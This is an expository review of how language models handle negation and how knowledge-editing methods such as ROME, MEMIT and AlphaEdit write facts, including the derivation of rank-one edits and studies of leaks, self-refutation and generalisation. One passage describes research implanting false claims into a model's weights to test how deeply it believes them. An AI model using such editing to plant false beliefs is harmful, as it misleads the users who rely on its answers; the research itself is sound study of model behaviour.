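Even at judging whether sentences are true, models are less reliable than the perfect score suggests. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) tested larger models on this task with 381,300 sentences generated from WordNet, a database of word meanings. About two thirds of the sentences contained a negation. From the fact that birds have bills, for example, they generated "Bills are commonly part of birds" (true) and "Bills are never part of birds" (false). They also replaced "birds" with a randomly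 chosen wrong match to generate "Bills are never part of human bodies" (true).

One of the models was Vicuna13B, a chat model with 13 billion weights that predicts text from left to right, as current chat models do. Before fine-tuning, it mostly answered "false" whenever it saw a negation, so it got 85.1% of the negated sentences right when they came from a real fact, such as the one about birds, but only 2.6% when they had a wrong partner, such as human bodies.

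After fine-tuning on 268,505 labelled sentences, Vicuna13B scored 94.4% and 97.2% on these two groups. The test used facts that did not appear in the training set, so the model had not just memorised answers. García-Ferrero and colleagues then varied the training sentences to find out what it had learned. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on three kinds of test sentence. The negation applies to the whole clause in the middle column, as in "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers", and to only part of the clause in the last, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context".

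| Training sentences | Affirmative | Whole clause negated | Part of clause negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only | 95.7 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Negated only | 4.5 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Affirmative and whole-clause negation | 95.8 | 96.1 | 34.6 |
| Affirmative and part-clause negation | 96.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| All | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.7 |

Guessing would score about 50%, so scores of 4.5% to 6.8% show a consistent error. A model trained only on affirmative sentences recognised the fact about bills and birds but ignored "never", so it gave nearly every negated sentence the label of its affirmative version. A model trained only on negated sentences made the reverse error, giving nearly every affirmative sentence the label of its negated version. The second result matters more for teaching denials, because training on many correctly labelled negated sentences left the model unable to judge the affirmative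 ones.

Adding affirmative sentences solved this problem, but a model trained on whole clauses negated with "not" and "never" still failed on most sentences with "in no context". Transfer from "in no context" to "not" and "never" worked well, so how far the training generalised depended on which forms of negation the model had seen.

What the models learned also depended on the type of fact. García-Ferrero and colleagues trained a separate copy of Vicuna13B on each of their 11 sentence patterns and tested it on the others. In the patterns about opposites, negated sentences such as "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context" are true, whereas in most other patterns a negated sentence built from a real fact is false. Copies trained on the opposites failed on the other patterns, and vice versa. They had apparently learned which label usually went with each sentence form.

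Vicuna13B probably already knew most of the facts in this test, since it did well on affirmative sentences before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly taught it how to label negated sentences about those facts. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning could teach the model that a claim is false if it didn't already know so.

### Do current models still ignore "not"?

Later models have improved but still make the old error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

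People rarely ask such questions, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake, although Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous. They also found that models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it, which suggests that strong knowledge of a fact makes its negation harder to handle.

It isn't clear that size alone helps. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier work by Truong and colleagues, in which larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, or even worse, unless developers had also trained them to follow instructions. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, the three Gemma 3 models, all trained to follow instructions, improved with size, changing their answers in 39%, 47% and 63% of cases from smallest to largest. The wording of a negation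 still matters. In the 2026 benchmark, accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not".

Yoon and colleagues also traced how "not" affects the computation inside Gemma 3 12B. It weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthens others that promote city names in general and a few specific cities such as "Paris". In one component that attends to words such as "Spain", adding "not" reduced the share of attention on those words from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model avoided the original answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated it. Even in those cases "not" had an effect, but it was too weak to overcome a well-supported answer.

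Fine-tuning on negated questions only partly corrected this. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B avoided the original answer in 96.8% of cases on the type of question it had trained on, up from 58.1%. But it now relied on stock replies. Within a category such as cities, the most common reply made up about 92% of all replies, up from about 9%. A model that answers "Paris" whenever it sees "not", for example, is wrong when asked what is not the capital of France. When the stock reply was also the answer to avoid, the model avoided it in only 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before the training.

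Yoon and colleagues did better with a method that requires a larger shift when the model was more confident of its original answer. On five other sets of questions, the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and the replies stayed varied. But when the answer to avoid was the model's top-ranked alternative, the model still avoided it only 40.2% of the time. They also included unlikelihood training in their comparison, which lowers the probability of an unwanted answer. Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues had tested unlikelihood training on the negated LAMA sentences in *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021).

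All these questions contain the word "not", which makes the model suppress the original answer. A model trained on "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" will usually be asked a question without "not", such as "What was her mother tongue?". Nothing in that question would make the model suppress "English", so it will avoid that answer only if training has changed what it retrieves when given her name.

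## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact, and what becomes of the word "not"?

Knowledge editing changes what a model retrieves when it processes a name such as Danielle Darrieux. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside CounterFact, changes a single matrix in the model so that it retrieves a new answer for that name. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) edits thousands of facts at once. Both methods calculate the change with a formula, so we can work out in advance how a "not" in the edited sentence could affect the change.

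### Keys and values

GPT models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 of them. A token's activations after each layer form its hidden state, and the next layer adds two contributions to it:

new state = old state + attention + feed-forward.

Attention brings in information from other tokens. In a GPT model, it can use only the current token and earlier ones. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's state by one matrix, suppresses the negative results, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix, W.

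Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that enters W, and the value Wk is the list that comes out. At the end of a person's name, the key identifies the person and the value carries properties the model has learned about them. All the pairs share the same numbers in W, so similar keys retrieve similar values, and a change made for one name can affect others.

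### Causal tracing

To find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues took 1,000 statements that the model completed correctly and ran each one three times. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state, and the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0%. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, and the probability fell to 8.5%. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its clean value. If the probability recovered, that state probably carried information needed for the correct answer.

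Restoring a late state at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. More surprisingly, restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name also helped. At layer 15, this raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. When the experimenters restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately, over ten neighbouring layers at a time, the feed-forward contributions at this token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They inferred that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

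The decisive state is sometimes earlier in the name, as at "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also found many factual traces in which feed-forward layers and attention did not have clearly separate roles. It cites earlier work that found discrepancies between tracing results and the effects of ROME edits. A successful edit at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there. For polarity, however, it matters only that ROME makes its change at the last token of the name.

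### ROME's three steps

Suppose an experimenter wants GPT-2 XL to continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".

ROME first computes the key. It runs the model on short random texts that end with the name, and averages the keys at "Darrieux" in one middle layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). It uses an average because the text before a name changes the key. When Meng and colleagues left out the random texts, a score that combines success on the edited prompt, on rephrasings and on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

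Second, ROME searches for a new value, v, a list of numbers that could replace the layer's output at "Darrieux". The search keeps the weights fixed and takes at most 20 steps to minimise the sum of two terms. One is −log P("English" | prompt), the same penalty as in ordinary training, averaged over random opening texts. The other measures how far the predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a" depart from those of the unedited model, so that the model still predicts "actress", for example.

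The third step changes the matrix so that k retrieves v:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Wk is the value retrieved for the name before the edit, so v − Wk is the change required. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles. Λ is a column divided by a single number, so it is also a column. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

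The formula solves a least-squares problem in which W′ must map k exactly to v while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible. If V contains the old values and W already fits them as well as it can, then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement W′k = v changes this to W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update.

It follows that the edit also changes the output for any other key q, by a fraction of v − Wk:

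share(q) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The share is 1 for the edited name itself. For the edit to stay specific, it should be close to 0 for everything else.

### An example in two dimensions

Real keys and values contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this invented example, the first number of a value pushes the model towards "French" and the second towards "English". The first number of a key marks French film actresses, and the second marks Darrieux herself. Her key is k = (1, 1), and another French film actress's key is q = (1, 0).

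Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Then Wk = (3, 0), so Darrieux's name pushes the model towards "French". The edit should produce v = (0, 3), so it must change the output by (−3, 3).

Suppose the first feature is more common in ordinary text than the second, and C has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and Λ = (−2.4, 2.4). The matrix added to W has the rows (−0.6, −2.4) and (0.6, 2.4), so W′ has the rows (1.4, −1.4) and (0.6, 2.4).

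| Key | Before the edit | After the ROME edit | After the same edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrieux (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Other actress (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.5) |

The other actress gets 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 of the change, and the model still treats her as a French speaker. Without C, her share would be 0.5 and the model would lean towards "English" for her too. Dividing by C concentrates the change in the feature that is rare in ordinary text, here the one specific to Darrieux.

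The full method works well by the usual measures. On 7,500 CounterFact records, Meng and colleagues found that ROME made the edit target more probable than the true answer in 100.0% of cases for the edited prompt and 96.4% for rephrasings. For neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL preferred the correct answer in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edits.

### Many facts at once

Applying ROME repeatedly damages the model. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, ROME's results began to deteriorate at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, the edit target was more probable than the true answer in only 50.2% of cases, compared with 98.9% for MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*.

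MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For every fact, it first finds a hidden state at layer 8, again at the last token of the subject, that would make the edit target likely. Layer 3 then supplies one sixth of the required change, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the gap after each layer because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

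Within a layer, it adds this matrix to W:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts. R is M₁ − WK₁, the difference between the desired values M₁ and those W currently returns. C₀ has the same role as C and includes a constant factor that sets how strongly the method protects old associations.

ROME sets the new value exactly, while MEMIT sets a compromise between the old value and the new one. In the example, with one new fact and C₀ equal to C, MEMIT would make only 1.25/2.25 = 56% of the change in that layer. Darrieux's value would move from (3, 0) to about (1.33, 1.67), which slightly favours "English". Meng and colleagues suggest that this compromise explains why ROME's edits work better than MEMIT's on rephrased prompts when there are only a few edits.

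The approach is still in use. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses MEMIT to represent methods that first locate a fact and then edit it. According to Liu and colleagues, most such methods solve variants of the same problem, in which the key comes from the subject's last token and the value leads to the edit target.

None of this provides for denying a fact. Meng and colleagues write each edit request as a triple (s, r, o) and exclude requests that give one subject two different objects for the same relation. A request can state that Darrieux's mother language is English, but it has no entry for negation. An experimenter who wants to write "not English" has to put the "not" in the prompt.

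### Where "not" can have an effect

The consequences of doing so can be derived from the procedure, without running an experiment. Compare two prompts:

- The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is
- The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not

The two prompts are identical up to "Darrieux". Attention in a GPT model never draws on later tokens, so the hidden states at "Darrieux" are identical in every layer. The key is therefore the same, and W′ returns the same value for it. A model edited to say "English" retrieves the edited value in both prompts before it has processed "is" or "not".

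The same holds if the experimenter edits with the negated sentence. ROME computes the key from texts that end with the subject's name, so nothing after the name can affect it. Replacing "is English" with "is not English" can therefore change only the value v in the formula, which ROME optimises on the whole prompt, including the "not". The edited model will retrieve this value at "Darrieux" with or without a "not" after the name.

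Only the computation at later tokens can then distinguish the two prompts. Attention can carry the value at "Darrieux" to the state at "not", and the model may have learned to use that information differently after a negation. Yoon and colleagues observed this in Gemma 3 12B, where "not" reduced attention to the subject.

This order of events doesn't by itself explain a leak, because an unedited GPT model also processes "Darrieux" before "not", and such models sometimes complete negated sentences correctly. But an edit may deliver its answer more strongly than ordinary training does. For the facts GPT-2 XL knew in the tracing experiment, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0%. After ROME edits, the target's probability exceeded the true answer's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts and 62.7 on rephrasings. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated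 an answer after "not" more often when they were more confident in it, so a negation strong enough to suppress an ordinary fact could be too weak to suppress an edited one.

### What a negated edit optimises

For the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", ROME takes everything before the last word as the prompt and "English" as the edit target. The first term of its search becomes

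−log P("English" | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not").

Minimising this term raises the probability of "English" after "is not". It places no direct limit on the probability of "English" after "is".

Suppose the search could settle on either of two values. With the first, the model gives "English" a probability of 0.96 after "is not" and 0.01 after "is", as the developer would hope. With the second, it gives "English" 0.96 in both cases. The first term is −ln 0.96 ≈ 0.04 for both values, so it doesn't favor the one that behaves like a denial. ROME's second term doesn't test the difference either, because it covers only what follows "Danielle Darrieux is a", which might preserve "French actress" but doesn't measure what the model predicts about her language. MEMIT's objective, as published, has only the first term.

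Even the better of these two values would be a strange way to represent a denial. The edit makes one word nearly certain after "is not", though many other languages would complete the sentence just as truthfully. The edit is a rule about when to produce a token, and a model could follow it perfectly without storing anything that excludes English.

The search may also find the undesirable value more easily. If a model often repeats the retrieved answer after "not", then making "English" the retrieved answer is already a good way to make it more likely there. This is a conjecture, but it agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that edited models mostly produce "English" in either case. They offer a similar explanation, that the edit ties the last token of the name to the target, while words such as "is" and "is not" contribute little.

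If so, good generalisation would spread the error further. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond". An edit meant to deny that Darrieux spoke English could likewise lead the model to write that she grew up in England.

### Where the derivation stops

The argument depends on "not" coming after the name. In "It is not true that the mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", the negation comes first, so attention can carry it into the state at "Darrieux", and the key may differ from the one in the edit. In the two-dimensional example, if the earlier negation changed the key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9), the share would be (0.25 + 0.9)/1.25 = 0.92, and the model would still retrieve almost all of the edited value. A larger change could prevent this. ROME averages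 over random texts to make the edit work despite such differences, which probably also makes the edit less sensitive to an earlier "not". How much a real negation changes a real key would have to be measured.

The argument doesn't apply to BERT, because BERT also reads later words, so a "not" after the name can change the state at the name. Fine-tuning also differs, because it can change how a model processes "not" itself. Even ROME slightly affects later tokens, because the edited layer also processes "is" and "not", and their keys may receive a small share of the change.

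### Reversed relations and synonyms

Swapping the subject and object of a sentence also causes trouble, as negation does. Meng and colleagues state that ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. MEMIT can edit many facts at once, but still only in one direction, even for symmetric relations. This is because a prompt that doesn't contain the subject's name doesn't produce that subject's key, so it doesn't retrieve the new value. Meng and colleagues also say in the ROME paper that they did not investigate logical knowledge.

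Niu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. After they changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They repeated the test with 937 edits about capitals. The edits worked on the original prompt in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the direction of the edit, but far less often in reverse.

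This test is somewhat harsh, because a model passes only if it now ranks Canada above Italy, yet the edit does not include the claim that Rome is no longer the capital of Italy. Still, the continuation "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" contradicts the edit on any ordinary reading. The edited model gives a new answer to one question but keeps the old fact when the relation is reversed.

Synonyms caused similar failures. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain", the model's completion was "dentist" again. This fits the account above, because different words produce a different key.

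A second synonym test kept the subject and changed the form of the answer. For 568 facts, the experimenters edited a person's field of work, for example changing Anaxagoras's from "philosophy" to "linguistics", and checked whether the model then preferred "linguist" to "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a". The scores were again much lower than on the edited prompt. The key should be nearly the same in both prompts, so the low scores suggest that the value promotes a particular word more than the fact it expresses. But ROME's second term deliberately keeps the predictions after "Anaxagoras is a" close to those of the unedited model, which may have caused part of this failure.

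Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The evidence from Meng and colleagues is more mixed. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model described him as a physician who invented the first vaccine, so the edit affected more than the word "medicine". In another case, they used ROME to write into GPT-J that the musician Frank Jakobsen plays pastoral, the musical genre. The edited model wrote that he had long been "grazing livestock in pastoral meadows".

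## What do edited models say when the edit or the question is negated?

The formulas behind ROME and MEMIT suggest that a "not" after a person's name has little effect on an edit. Liu and colleagues tested this by editing models with affirmative and negated versions of the same sentences, then having the edited models complete both versions.

Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The methods included MEMIT and several of its successors, such as AlphaEdit and EMMET, but not ROME, so the results apply to ROME only by analogy. They made 2,000 edits from each of four data sets, in batches of 100, and improved most of the methods by protecting earlier edits during each new batch.

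### Four combinations of edit and test

Liu and colleagues tested all four combinations of an affirmative or negated edit with an affirmative or negated test prompt. For each combination, they counted how often the model produced exactly the edit target, which is "English" in the Darrieux example. The table shows the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, in per cent. The Darrieux example comes from the Multi-CounterFact data set.

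| Edit | Test prompt | Multi-CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

The last row shows how often edits leaked. After an edit that said "not English", the model completed the plain sentence with "English" in 81.5% of the Multi-CounterFact cases. The other eight methods leaked at similar rates on this data set, 75.6% to 86.4% on Llama and 63.1% to 81.9% on Qwen.

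Most models already reject the false targets in CounterFact, so a method that changed nothing would have scored well on these edits. Instead, the edits seem to have taught the models the false claims that the edits negated.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models produced these words, but the edits probably caused most of the leaks. Before editing, GPT-2 XL favoured the false answer in only 22.2% of CounterFact cases, even by the looser comparison rule.

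The missing baseline matters more for the second row, where the edit is affirmative and only the test contains "not". The target appeared about 71% as often with "not" as without it (69.4/98.2). Yoon and colleagues found that unedited models repeated an answer they knew in 37% to 71% of cases when the question contained "not". The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but editing may have added little to a weakness the models already had. An experimenter could test this by giving the unedited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counting how often it answers "French".

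### How much difference did "not" make?

Liu and colleagues describe the differences between the four combinations as marginal. For MEMIT on Llama and Multi-CounterFact, adding "not" to the test after an affirmative edit lowered the rate by 28.8 percentage points. Adding "not" to the edit lowered it by 16.7 points when the test was affirmative. A model that understands negation would show far larger drops. The drops fit MEMIT's calculation, in which "not" still has some influence on the value and the later processing.

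In some tests, the word "not" made almost no difference. When MEMIT edited Qwen with negated sentences from MQuAKE, the model produced the target in 43.0% of cases after "not" and 43.9% without it. With affirmative edits, it produced the target after "not" slightly more often, in 45.6% of cases, so the negated edits had no advantage even on the sentences they were written for.

After affirmative edits from Wiki-CounterFact, Llama models edited with the nine methods produced the target after "not" only 4.2% to 8.2% of the time (6.2% with MEMIT), and Qwen models did so 2.2% to 14.8% of the time. This data set is therefore an exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four data sets when the test is negated. They also write that producing the target after "not" was usually more common on Wiki-CounterFact than on the other data sets, but their tables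 show the opposite.

Despite the low exact-match figures, the models often failed to handle "not" correctly. Where exact match gives 6.2%, the comparison rule gives 80.3%, the share of cases in which the edit target was still more probable than the old answer. If the edit says that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, "French" should be more probable than "English" after "is not". Instead, some other continuation usually came first, and the edited answer stayed ahead of the old one.

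The scoring rule also affects the leak rate on Wiki-CounterFact. After a negated edit with MEMIT, Llama produced the target in 43.6% of affirmative tests but gave it a higher probability than the old answer in 88.7%. The tables therefore support the claim that negated edits leak on all four data sets, though less strongly for Wiki-CounterFact. Under exact match, only three of the data sets support the claim that models ignore a negated question.

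Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda can make the classifier label it a gibbon, even though the noise has nothing to do with gibbons. The researchers suspect that edits work through similar shortcuts, which produce the desired word without changing the knowledge stored in the model.

Their results support a narrower conclusion, that an edit associates a name with a word. The association may still carry meaning, as when the model with the edit about Pierre Curie went on to describe him as a physician. The second row of the table could also come from a model that learned from an affirmative edit that Darrieux spoke English but handles "not" badly. The leaks after negated edits are harder to explain this way, because the model never received an affirmative sentence.

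### Is the edited sentence true?

Completion tests give a model credit for producing a particular word, so Liu and colleagues instead showed the edited models the whole statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether it was true or false. After an affirmative edit, the answer should be "true".

The edited models scored much lower on judging statements than on the completion test. On Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT had an efficacy of 93.4% on Qwen, but the edited model judged 37.3% of the statements correctly. For Llama, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. On MQuAKE, Qwen judged 14.9% of the statements correctly and Llama 32.8%. The small model had shown the same gap when it learned to place Grace Stone Coates at San Salvador University but didn't judge the sentence true.

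Some of the drop may come from the test itself. The prompt told the model to act as a strict fact-checker, which encourages doubt, and the desired answer was always "true". A model that tended to answer "false" in general would therefore score badly even if the edit had worked. Liu and colleagues didn't include statements that should have remained false, which would have revealed this tendency.

The scoring also made the results look slightly worse. Liu and colleagues left out statements that a model called true both before and after editing, but kept those that it called true before and false after. For example, a model might call 20 of 100 statements true before editing. If it calls 15 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80 true after editing, their rule leaves out the 15 and gives a score of 40/85, or about 47%. Leaving out all 20 would give 40/80, or 50%. A bias of this size can't explain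 a gap of more than 50 points between efficacy and accuracy.

On Qwen, accuracy on the true-or-false test was higher than efficacy in four of the 36 combinations of method and data set, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that every method did worse on that test. The largest gap was for EMMET on MQuAKE, with an efficacy of 38.2% and an accuracy of 74.1%.

The published true-or-false results cover only affirmative edits. After a negated edit, the correct answer to "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" would be "false". Qwen often answered "false" even after an edit that affirmed the statement, so it would probably do so after a negated edit too. It could then pass the true-or-false test but still complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and a developer who ran only the true-or-false test would wrongly conclude that the denial had worked.

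### Do edits reach beyond the edited sentence?

AlphaEdit is a successor of MEMIT that restricts each edit to disturb other stored facts as little as possible. It did well on the ordinary completion test, with an efficacy of 95.6% for Llama on Multi-CounterFact. Slocum and colleagues used it in their study of belief depth to test whether an edit could make a model apply a false claim in other tasks and defend it.

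Their false claims came with several paragraphs of supporting detail, too much for a single edit, so they split each description into single-sentence claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite these as edits with a subject, an old object and a new object. One edit changed the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. They applied the edits to Llama 3.3 70B, tried several variations of the technique and reported the best.

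AlphaEdit still did poorly on practical tasks, questions about the claim's consequences and numerical estimates. The edited models often adopted only one aspect of a claim, and they abandoned the claims when challenged. By contrast, a model given the claim in its prompt used it consistently in most practical tasks, although it also abandoned the claim when challenged.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because splitting a description into separate edits removes the connections between its parts. But a developer who wants a model to act on a correction needs those connections, and a high efficacy score evidently doesn't guarantee them.

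If negated edits are equally shallow, their leaks may be too. A model edited with "not English" might complete a sentence with "English" and still book a French-speaking interviewer for Darrieux. Liu and colleagues tested only completions and true-or-false judgements, so their leak rates don't measure how often a model would act on the false claim.

### Giving the new answer and then withdrawing it

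Tests that check only a short completion can also count an edit as a success when the model would reject the edited answer if it kept writing. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often give the edited answer and then reject it. In one case, the researchers edited a model to say that cricket was created in Australia rather than England. When asked to think step by step, the model first answered "Australia", but then wrote that the game was actually created in England and concluded with that answer.

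Li and colleagues measured how often this happened in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked some questions directly. In others, they offered the old and new answers as options and asked the model to choose one and describe the subject. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the responses and counted a self-refutation only if the response asserted the new answer, explicitly negated it and did not return to it at the end.

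Among edits where the model gave the new answer to a direct question, the self-refutation rate is the percentage with at least one such response. The table shows this rate for invented changes, such as the one about cricket, and for real changes in the world. All the facts come from the two-step questions in MQuAKE. AdaLoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and WISE routes some questions to a separate memory.

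| Method | Llama, invented | Llama, real | Qwen, invented | Qwen, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 47.3 | 16.4 | 29.2 | 20.1 |
| MEMIT | 24.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 9.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4 | 5.4 | 30.8 | 30.1 |
| EMMET | 22.9 | 4.2 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 9.5 | 74.5 | 33.7 |

These rates overstate how often a user would see a self-refutation, because they count an edit if the model refutes itself in even one response. If a model had a 7% chance of refuting itself in each of five independent responses, it would do so at least once for 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, of edits. The prompts that offered both answers were also designed to cue the old one. With direct questions only, the rates on Llama ranged from 4.1% to 29.3%.

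Real changes led to fewer self-refutations in every row, though the difference for AlphaEdit on Qwen was tiny. One possible reason is that real changes are more plausible. Another is that many of them were already in the models' training data, since the unedited models answered more than half of the two-step questions about real changes correctly. Either explanation fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that a claim is easier to implant in a model that already assigned it a high probability.

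With the invented changes, the model usually returned to the truth. If a developer instead replaced a false belief with a true one, the model would return to the false belief, for example by answering "French" and then adding that Darrieux's mother tongue was in fact English. This kind of leak might be rarer than the results with invented changes suggest, because a correct answer is more likely to agree with the other facts the model has learned about her.

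Liu and colleagues found that edited models often still gave the edited answer when a "not" was added, whereas Li and colleagues found that models often stopped holding to the edited answer within a few more sentences. The two results are compatible. An edit raises the probability of one word after one kind of prompt, so the word can appear there even where it doesn't fit. As the model writes more, it draws on other facts about the subject that the edit didn't change, and these may support the old answer.

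### Can an explanation prevent the reversal?

Li and colleagues argue that self-refutation is a basic flaw of writing isolated facts into a model, rather than a side effect of poor editing methods. To test this, they forced unedited models to begin each response with the new answer. Qwen still refuted itself in 95.6% of cases.

This evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The unedited model had no reason to accept the new answer, so it was correcting an error that the experimenters had made it say. Editing at least changes what a model retrieves for the subject's name. For most methods in the table, the rate was far below 95.6%, so editing apparently did more than force the first few words.

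Li and colleagues then added to the prompt an invented news article explaining how the change had come about. For a claim that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, the article might describe a diplomatic agreement to dismantle and rebuild it. The unedited Qwen model's rate fell from 95.6% to 6.6%, and the edited models' rates fell to near zero.

They attribute this to the causal explanation. But each article also had to state the new answer clearly and say explicitly that the old one no longer held. The experiment didn't include articles with the same denial but no explanation, which might have worked almost as well.

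Li and colleagues developed a training method called CODE to keep the benefit without the article in the prompt. CODE first fine-tunes the model on answers it gave with the article in its prompt. The model then answers without the article, and further training brings its word probabilities closer to those it would have had with the article. On invented changes, CODE had self-refutation rates between 4.4% and 11.9%. On two-step questions, the full method had rates of 6.5% for Llama and 5.8% for Qwen, compared with 22.7% and 54.4% for a version without the articles.

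A model can have a low self-refutation rate without having learned the new fact well. When Li and colleagues left out the first stage of CODE, Llama refuted itself in 0.9% of the edits that counted, but answered only 12.0% of the two-step questions correctly. With the full method, it answered 67.0% correctly.

### What else should an edit change?

A successful edit should also change the answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generated such questions automatically. They searched DBpedia, a public database of facts, for regularities and had a language model turn them into questions. For example, if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, one regularity suggests that her husband's nationality should change too.

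The tests covered ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning on three versions of GPT-2, and a method called Knowledge Neurons only on the largest, GPT-2 XL. Answers were scored by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how far their words overlap with the expected answer. ROME on GPT-2 Medium scored 16.4 on edited facts and 8.7 on related ones. Fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 on edited facts and 0.5 on related ones. Knowledge Neurons scored higher on related facts (14.3) than on edited ones (1.3).

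Moteu Ngoli and colleagues conclude that the methods insert facts accurately but fail on their consequences. The first part doesn't fit their results, because the best score on edited facts was only 24.6. The questions about related facts are also a doubtful measure of consequences. A model could answer one sample question, about Carl Sagan's occupation, from ordinary knowledge, which might explain the reversal for Knowledge Neurons. None of the questions tests a negated edit.

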